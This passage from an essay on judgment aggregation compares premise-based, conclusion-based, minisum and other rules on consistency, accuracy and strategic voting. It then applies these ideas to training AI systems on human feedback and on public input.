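Minisum therefore sometimes follows the majority on the premises and sometimes the majority on the conclusion. In the government example, the majorities for the three spending increases each have a margin of 1, and the majority against a tax rise has a margin of 3. Minisum rejects the tax rise and one of the increases, but it doesn't determine which increase, because the three members' positions tie at a total distance of 4. It also protects the natural habitat that the premise-based procedure left unprotected, by accepting one of the three legislators' reasons, again with a three-way tie.

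### Can minisum overrule everyone?

Minisum respects the unanimous verdict in these cases, and on the contract agenda it always does. Lang and colleagues report that it doesn't in general, and one of their examples, with a small addition, shows why. Three planners all accept that a tunnel will be built. The route has four sections, and the planners vote on three propositions for each: "if the tunnel is built, this section will use method A or method B", "this section will use method A" and "this section will use method B". For every section, the first planner accepts the conditional and method A, the second accepts the conditional and method B, and the third rejects all three propositions.

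On every section, the majority accepts the conditional and rejects both methods, which contradicts the unanimous view that the tunnel will be built. The planners can keep that view only by overruling one two-to-one majority on each section, which adds 4 to the total distance. Giving up the tunnel removes all four conflicts and adds only 3. Minisum therefore selects the outcome with no tunnel, at a total distance of 15 rather than 16, although nobody on the panel believes that the tunnel won't be built. With three sections, as in the original example, the two options tie at 12.

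The *ranked agenda rule* avoids this. It considers propositions from most to least supported and accepts each one unless it conflicts with those already accepted. This is a sequential priority procedure in which the votes set the order, and unanimous verdicts always survive because they come first and can't conflict with one another. But Lang and colleagues show that the rule, unlike minisum, lacks a property called reinforcement, so two panels could select the same position separately but a different one when they vote together. Which failure is worse probably depends on the group, but a panel will have a hard time justifying a verdict that all its members rejected.

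### Ties and double counting

A group can break ties in several ways, but each adds something to the rule. Giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity. A court could favour the defendant in a tie, but it would still have to choose between (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), or announce only that some element of the claim is missing. In the court of three, judges 2 and 3 have mirror-image views on p and q, so a tie-break that treats the judges alike and the premises alike can't select either (1,0,0) or (0,1,0) over the other. It has to select (1,1,1), even though two of the three judges reject liability.

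Duddy and Piggins, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, object that the Hamming distance can double-count disagreements. Judges 1 and 2 agree that there was a contract but disagree about the breach. Their disagreement about liability follows from this, but the Hamming distance counts it separately and puts them 2 apart. Duddy and Piggins instead count the fewest steps needed to turn one judgment set into the other, moving only through coherent sets. Each step connects two coherent sets that have no third between them. A set is between two others if it keeps everything they agree on.

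On the contract agenda, (1,1,1) is one step from (1,0,0) and one from (0,1,0), and each of these is one step from (0,0,0). The other two pairs are two steps apart. For the court of three, the totals are now 2 for (1,1,1), 3 for (1,0,0), 3 for (0,1,0) and 4 for (0,0,0). Since (1,1,1) has the lowest total, there is no longer a tie, and the defendant is liable.

However, these distances count only disagreements about p and q. Minimising their sum means following the majority on each premise, so on this agenda the new rule is the same as the premise-based procedure. Suppose one judge of seven holds (1,1,1), three hold (1,0,0) and three hold (0,1,0). The new distance selects (1,1,1), with a total of 6 against 7, 7 and 8, so the defendant is liable although six judges reject liability. The Hamming distance gives weight to the votes on the conclusion by counting it separately. With this distance,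 (1,1,1) has a total of 12, while (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) tie at 8, so liability fails. Lang and colleagues also show that, on another agenda, the new distance can overrule a consistent majority in favour of a position that only three of eleven members hold.

Double counting remains a problem if somebody can choose how many times a question appears. Suppose the agenda for the court of seven contained four equivalent versions of r, such as "the defendant is liable" and "the plaintiff should win". Overruling the majority on all four would add 4 to the total, while overruling it on p or q would still add only 3. The defendant would then win because of how the clerk wrote the agenda. A group using minisum should therefore settle the agenda before anyone knows the votes, and keep restatements off it.

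Miller and Osherson propose other distance-based methods. *Endpoint* selects the consistent position closest to the majority position. On the court of seven it ties between (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), because it ignores the size of the majorities. Their other two methods change as few individual judgments as possible until the majority position becomes consistent. *Full* requires every altered judgment set to be consistent, and it produces the same three-way tie, since each outcome needs two changes. *Output* drops that requirement, so it selects (1,1,1) by changing a single vote on r.

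### Computing the answer

The contract court has only four candidates to compare, but an agenda with twenty independent premises has more than a million, and each further premise doubles the number. Endriss and de Haan (2015) show in *Complexity of the Winner Determination Problem in Judgment Aggregation* that finding the minisum outcome is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The task is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a fast algorithm could solve with a few calls to an NP solver. Computing the outcome of the ranked agenda rule is at least as hard.

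So no algorithm can compute minisum in polynomial time on every agenda unless P = NP. But this is a worst-case result, and it needn't be a problem for a committee with a dozen questions.

For large agendas, Grandi proposed the *average-voter rule*, which selects, from the positions that members submitted, the one with the smallest total distance to the rest. With seven judges, there are at most seven positions to compare, however long the agenda is. The outcome is consistent because some member holds it. For the same reason, it never overrules a unanimous verdict, so the planners would keep their tunnel. On an aligned profile with an odd number of members, the rule selects the median member's position, just as majority voting does.

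The average-voter rule can't select a compromise that nobody proposed. In the earlier example, three people each say yes to a different one of three unconnected questions. The majority says no to all three, which is consistent and has a total distance of 3 from the members' positions. The average-voter rule has to choose one of those positions, each with a total distance of 4, so its result includes a yes to a question that two of the three people answered with no.

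## How the routes compare on accuracy, strategic voting and use in AI systems

A group's judgments can be consistent and still be wrong. In the contract case, there is a fact about whether the parties had a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it, so we can ask how often each procedure produces the correct ruling. We can also ask what happens when members misreport their views to get the ruling they want. Both questions matter to AI developers who train systems on the combined judgments of many people.

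### Accuracy

Comparisons of accuracy usually start from the Condorcet jury theorem. It assumes that each member of a group has the same probability, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) uses the theorem to compare premise-based and conclusion-based voting.

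If three judges are each right about each premise with independent probability 0.7, the majority is right about a given premise with probability 0.784. This is the sum of the probabilities that all three judges are right (0.343) and that exactly two are (0.441). If the defendant is liable, the premise-based procedure gives the right verdict only when the majority is right about both premises, which has probability 0.784², or about 0.61. A single judge gets both premises right with probability 0.49, and the probability that at least two of the three judges each do so is also 0.49, to two decimal places.

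If only one premise is true, the defendant isn't liable and the conclusion vote does better. The premise-based procedure goes wrong when the court accepts both the true premise and the false one, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.17. A single judge makes this mistake with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but the conclusion vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three judges make it, which has probability 0.11.

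| Which premises are true | Premise-based: probability of the right ruling | Conclusion-based: probability of the right ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| One | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If each premise is independently true half the time, both procedures reach the right verdict in about 81% of cases. The premise-based procedure wrongly finds liability in 9.6% of all cases and wrongly denies it in another 9.6%. The conclusion vote wrongly finds liability less often, in 6.3% of cases, but wrongly denies it in 12.9%. A court of three therefore has some reason to vote on the conclusion if it thinks wrongly holding a defendant liable is worse than wrongly rejecting a plaintiff's claim.

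When both premises are true and each judge's competence is between 0.5 and about 0.71, the range in List's calculation, adding judges makes voting on the premises more accurate and voting on the conclusion less accurate. A large court will almost certainly accept both premises but reject the conclusion.

Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004) show in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* that the premise-based procedure also does better if the court has to be right for the right reasons. In the example, the three-judge court gets both premises right with probability 0.61, regardless of which premises are true, while the probability that most of the judges are each right about both is 0.49.

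### Where minisum fits

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, treat the minisum rule as a compromise between the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. They multiply disagreements about the conclusion by a weight t before adding up the distances. Setting t to 0 gives the premise-based procedure, setting it to 1 gives minisum, and as t grows without limit the rule becomes a vote on the conclusion.

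If a large group votes on two premises that are both true, and each member is right about each premise with probability c, then a share c of the group accepts each premise and a share c² accepts the conclusion. The majorities conflict if c² is below one half. Overruling the majority on the conclusion then adds 1 − 2c² per member to the total distance, and overruling the majority on one premise adds 2c − 1. Minisum reaches the right answer if the first amount is smaller, which requires c² + c > 1, or c above 0.618. The premise-based procedure requires only c above 0.5, and the conclusion vote requires c above 0.707. With three premises, the threshold rises to about 0.68 for minisum and 0.79 for the conclusion vote.

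A large group whose competence is above one half but below its rule's threshold rejects the conclusion whatever the facts are. It is right only when the conclusion is false, which is 75% of the time if there are two premises and each is true half the time.

In small groups, chance alone can produce a majority for a false premise, so when competence is low the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion too readily. Hartmann and colleagues find that giving the conclusion more weight helps. At a competence of 0.8 the three rules hardly differ. Hartmann and colleagues also tested a heavier penalty for wrongly accepting the conclusion than for wrongly rejecting it. With eleven members, a competence of 0.7 and each premise true with probability 0.7, the premise-based procedure still performed best. However, the conclusion is true about half the time in that test, and the penalty would matter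 more if the conclusion were rarely true.

Earlier simulations by Pigozzi and Hartmann were more favorable to minisum. It beat both other procedures in groups of three. In groups of up to 51, minisum did best at moderate competence, the conclusion vote at low competence, and the premise-based procedure, by a small margin, at high competence.

The result for groups of three depends on how one counts ties. The formula counts a tie as a success if the right position is among the tied ones. With three judges, minisum gives the same ruling as the other two procedures on every profile except the discursive dilemma, where it ties between liability and no liability. Its whole advantage there comes from counting this tie as a success, although a real court would still have to break it. Minisum gives the same rulings as the conclusion vote if the court breaks the tie in the defendant's favour, and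 the same rulings as the premise-based procedure if the court breaks it in the plaintiff's favour.

Pigozzi and Hartmann also report that minisum is almost always right at a competence of about 0.5 when each premise is true with probability 0.2. In that case the conclusion is false 96% of the time, so a court that rejected every claim would be right just as often.

### Misleading evidence

Dietrich and List extend the jury theorem to numerical estimates in their 2026 paper. They call a person competent on a variable if that person is more likely than not to avoid overestimating it and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. If the members are independent and equally competent, the probability that the median estimate is right approaches one as the group grows. Inconsistencies between the medians then disappear too, because the true values are consistent. The condition is stricter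 than it looks, since both probabilities can exceed one half only if the person has some chance of being exactly right. That assumption is reasonable for a five-point rating but much less so for a country's GDP in euros.

The bigger problem is that judges hear the same witnesses and read the same documents, so a forged contract that fools one judge will probably fool the others. Dietrich and List therefore let each judge's competence vary from case to case, and require only that it exceed one half by a given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy has a ceiling.

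For example, suppose that on a given premise the evidence is sound in 90% of cases, where each judge is right with probability 0.7, and misleading in the other 10%, where each is right with probability 0.3. Three judges get the premise right 73% of the time and seven get it right 80% of the time, but no number of judges can do better than 90%. If the two premises rest on separate evidence of this quality, even a very large court that votes on the premises will reject about a fifth of sound claims, a share that better evidence would lower.

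### Voting against one's own views

In the original court of three, judge 2 thinks there was a contract but no breach, and so opposes liability. Under the premise-based procedure, the defendant is liable. But if judge 2 falsely votes that there was no contract, that premise fails by two votes to one and the defendant wins. Judge 3 can get the same result by falsely voting that there was no breach. A vote on the conclusion gives neither judge a reason to lie.

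In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group's verdict on some proposition could reverse that verdict by submitting a different judgment set. They prove that a rule satisfying universal domain is non-manipulable if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that an extra vote for a proposition never turns its acceptance into rejection.

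Independence is necessary because a rule that violates it gives different verdicts on some proposition in two profiles with the same votes on that proposition. If members switch from the first profile to the second one at a time, the verdict flips at some step, even though the member who switches at that step has the same view on the proposition before and after. One of the two verdicts matches that view, so a member whose honest judgment set leads to the other verdict can gain by submitting the alternative set.

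The premise-based, sequential and distance-based rules all give up independence, so they are all manipulable on some profiles. Dietrich and List show that on a path-connected agenda, a non-manipulable rule must be a dictatorship if it satisfies universal domain and collective rationality and can reach either verdict on every contingent proposition. A court that takes the law as fixed can avoid manipulation by requiring unanimity for each of p, q and r, but this gives every judge a veto.

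The theorem doesn't measure how easy manipulation is. On the court of seven, five judges accept each premise, so no single judge can defeat liability under the premise-based procedure. Both judges who hold (1,0,0) would have to reject p. Minisum is easier to manipulate on this profile. If one of those two judges reports (0,0,0), the totals for (1,1,1) and (0,1,0) tie at 9, and a court that favours the defendant in a tie rejects liability.

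Members' incentives to vote strategically also depend on which distance is used. The *drastic distance* between two judgment sets is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise, so minimising the total distance selects the position submitted by the most members. Someone who cares only about seeing their exact position adopted can't gain by submitting another one. But people often care about only part of the outcome. On the court of seven, (1,1,1) would win with three votes, but the two judges who hold (1,0,0) can block liability by both submitting (0,1,0), which then has four votes.

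### Outcomes or reasons

An opportunity to manipulate matters only if a member wants to use it. Dietrich and List distinguish members who care about the outcome from members who care about the reasons. A reason-oriented judge wants the court to get the premises right and can't gain from a false vote under the premise-based procedure, because each premise gets its own majority vote. Judge 2's false vote against p would make the court's finding on the contract worse in judge 2's own view.

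Outcome-oriented judges care only about liability. If all the judges are outcome-oriented, those who favour liability do best by accepting both premises, and those who oppose it do best by rejecting both. Dietrich and List show that the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures then give the same ruling. On the court of seven, each premise would get three votes, so the defendant would win.

This seems to me a serious problem for Pettit's argument. The court would announce that there was no contract and no breach, even though five of its seven judges believe there was a contract and five believe there was a breach. The losing plaintiff would be contesting reasons that most of the judges don't hold. The case for voting on premises therefore depends partly on choosing judges who care about the findings.

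Members can also manipulate numerical estimates. If a panel averages its members' estimates, anyone who thinks the average is too low can raise it by exaggerating. Using the median of a single variable removes this incentive, because someone whose estimate is already above the median can't raise it by going higher. But Dietrich and List prove that once three or more variables constrain one another, no non-manipulable rule can simultaneously handle every profile, give consistent results, count members equally and treat competing positions neutrally.

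### Human feedback as aggregation

AI developers face these problems when they train language models on human feedback. In the standard method, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses, and training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method amounts to a voting rule when the raters disagree about which responses are good.

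Under idealised conditions, the rule is close to one that Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. It ranks each response by how often raters would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The reward model always produces a consistent ranking because it gives each response a score, but it has to give up independence to do so.

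Suppose three raters prefer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it ranks first with an average of 70%. Without C, A would rank first. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, the ranking of A and B depends on how many paraphrases are in the sample. The clerk who lists the same question four times changes a minisum verdict in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, although someone must still decide which responses count as close.

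They also report a theorem that reward models with restricted scoring functions can rank a response below one that every rater considers worse. An alternative is to train the model towards a *maximal lottery*, a random choice among responses that no other lottery beats on average. This avoids picking an arbitrary winner when majority preferences form a cycle, but users who ask the same question may get different answers, which is a poor fit for a system that must apply one policy to everybody.

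Another approach is to give the model written principles and ask the public which ones to include. Halpern and colleagues cite *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, as an example, and note that resolving conflicts between principles still takes discretion. Majority votes on the principles don't remove the need for discretion. For example, a policy might be to withhold a reply if and only if it gives medical advice and the advice could cause harm. If seven raters divide like the court of seven, a majority will agree that a reply gives medical advice, a majority will agree that the advice could cause harm, and a majority will still agree that the system should send it.

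Conflicts can also stay hidden until participants have to make trade-offs. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent simulated people in discussions of AI policy. When the agents drafted policies in ordinary prose, they agreed in the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, which produced more disagreement.

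Numerical ratings can conflict too. If three people divide a budget among three priorities, each giving 60% to a different one and 20% to each of the others, the median for every priority is 20%, and 40% of the money is left over. Averages always add up to 100%, but people can shift them by exaggerating. Averages can also conflict when one quantity must equal the product of two others. In Dietrich and List's GDP example, the average forecasts for productivity and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP forecast is about 3,016 billion. A system that learned each average separately would give users a GDP figure that didn't match its productivity and employment figures. It would do better to learn estimates of productivity and employment and calculate GDP from them.

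The accuracy results only partly apply to AI systems. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, observe that the jury theorem applies only when there is a fact for voters to be right about, such as whether a drug dose is dangerous. People who doubt that moral questions have objective answers therefore can't use the theorem to defend a public vote on an AI system's values. Those who accept such answers would still have to show that the public's judgments are competent and independent enough, and the same theorem could be used to defend a vote by a panel of moral experts instead.

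### Changing order and new information

An AI system usually answers questions one at a time. If it also sticks to its earlier answers, it follows a sequential priority procedure in an order the user chooses. With the medical labels above, a user who asks about the advice and the harm first would be told that the system should withhold the reply, while a user who first asks whether to withhold it would be told no. Working out the whole position in advance, by voting on premises or by minisum, keeps the order of the questions from changing the answer.

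New information causes a less obvious problem. Suppose two of seven judges hold (1,1,1), three hold (1,0,0) and two hold (0,1,0). Majorities accept p by five to two and q by four to three, and reject r by five to two. Minisum overrules the narrow majority on q and selects (1,0,0), so the defendant isn't liable. Then an expert proves that the contract was valid (p). The two judges who rejected p now accept it, which commits them to liability. The majority becomes (1,1,1) and the defendant is liable, even though the proof only confirmed what the court already believed.

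Voting on the conclusion flips the result in the same way, because the votes for liability rise from two to four. The premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable both before and after. In general, it handles news about one premise well as long as the judges don't change their minds about the others. News about the conclusion is harder to handle, because a judge who held (1,1,1) and learns that the defendant isn't liable has to give up p or q, and the procedure doesn't determine which.

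On the contract agenda, with an odd number of raters, the routes compare as follows:

| Route | One consistent answer | Order of questions | False votes | Stated reasons | Proof of a premise the group already accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Yes | No effect once the premises are fixed | Can pay off for raters who care about the conclusion | Yes | Verdict stays |
| Conclusion-based | On the conclusion only | No effect | Never pay off | None | Can flip the verdict |
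| Sequential | Yes | Can change the answer | Can pay off | Yes, but a ruling taken first can dictate them | Can flip the verdict if the conclusion comes first |
| Minisum | Yes, apart from ties | No effect | Can pay off | Yes, but the vote on the conclusion can alter them | Can flip the verdict |
| Majority voting on aligned opinions | Yes | No effect | Never pay off while the reported opinions stay aligned | Yes | Verdict stays |

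These entries follow from the theorems and worked examples, not from trials with raters. Anthis and colleagues tested strategic input and speaking order experimentally, in a setting where an AI model wrote the group's policy after a discussion. Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, people had more influence on the budget if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Telling agents to exaggerate those numbers also increased influence, but by less than telling them to state the numbers plainly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. A formal rule that counts only judgment sets would ignore message length and speaking order, though raters could still gain by submitting judgments they don't hold.
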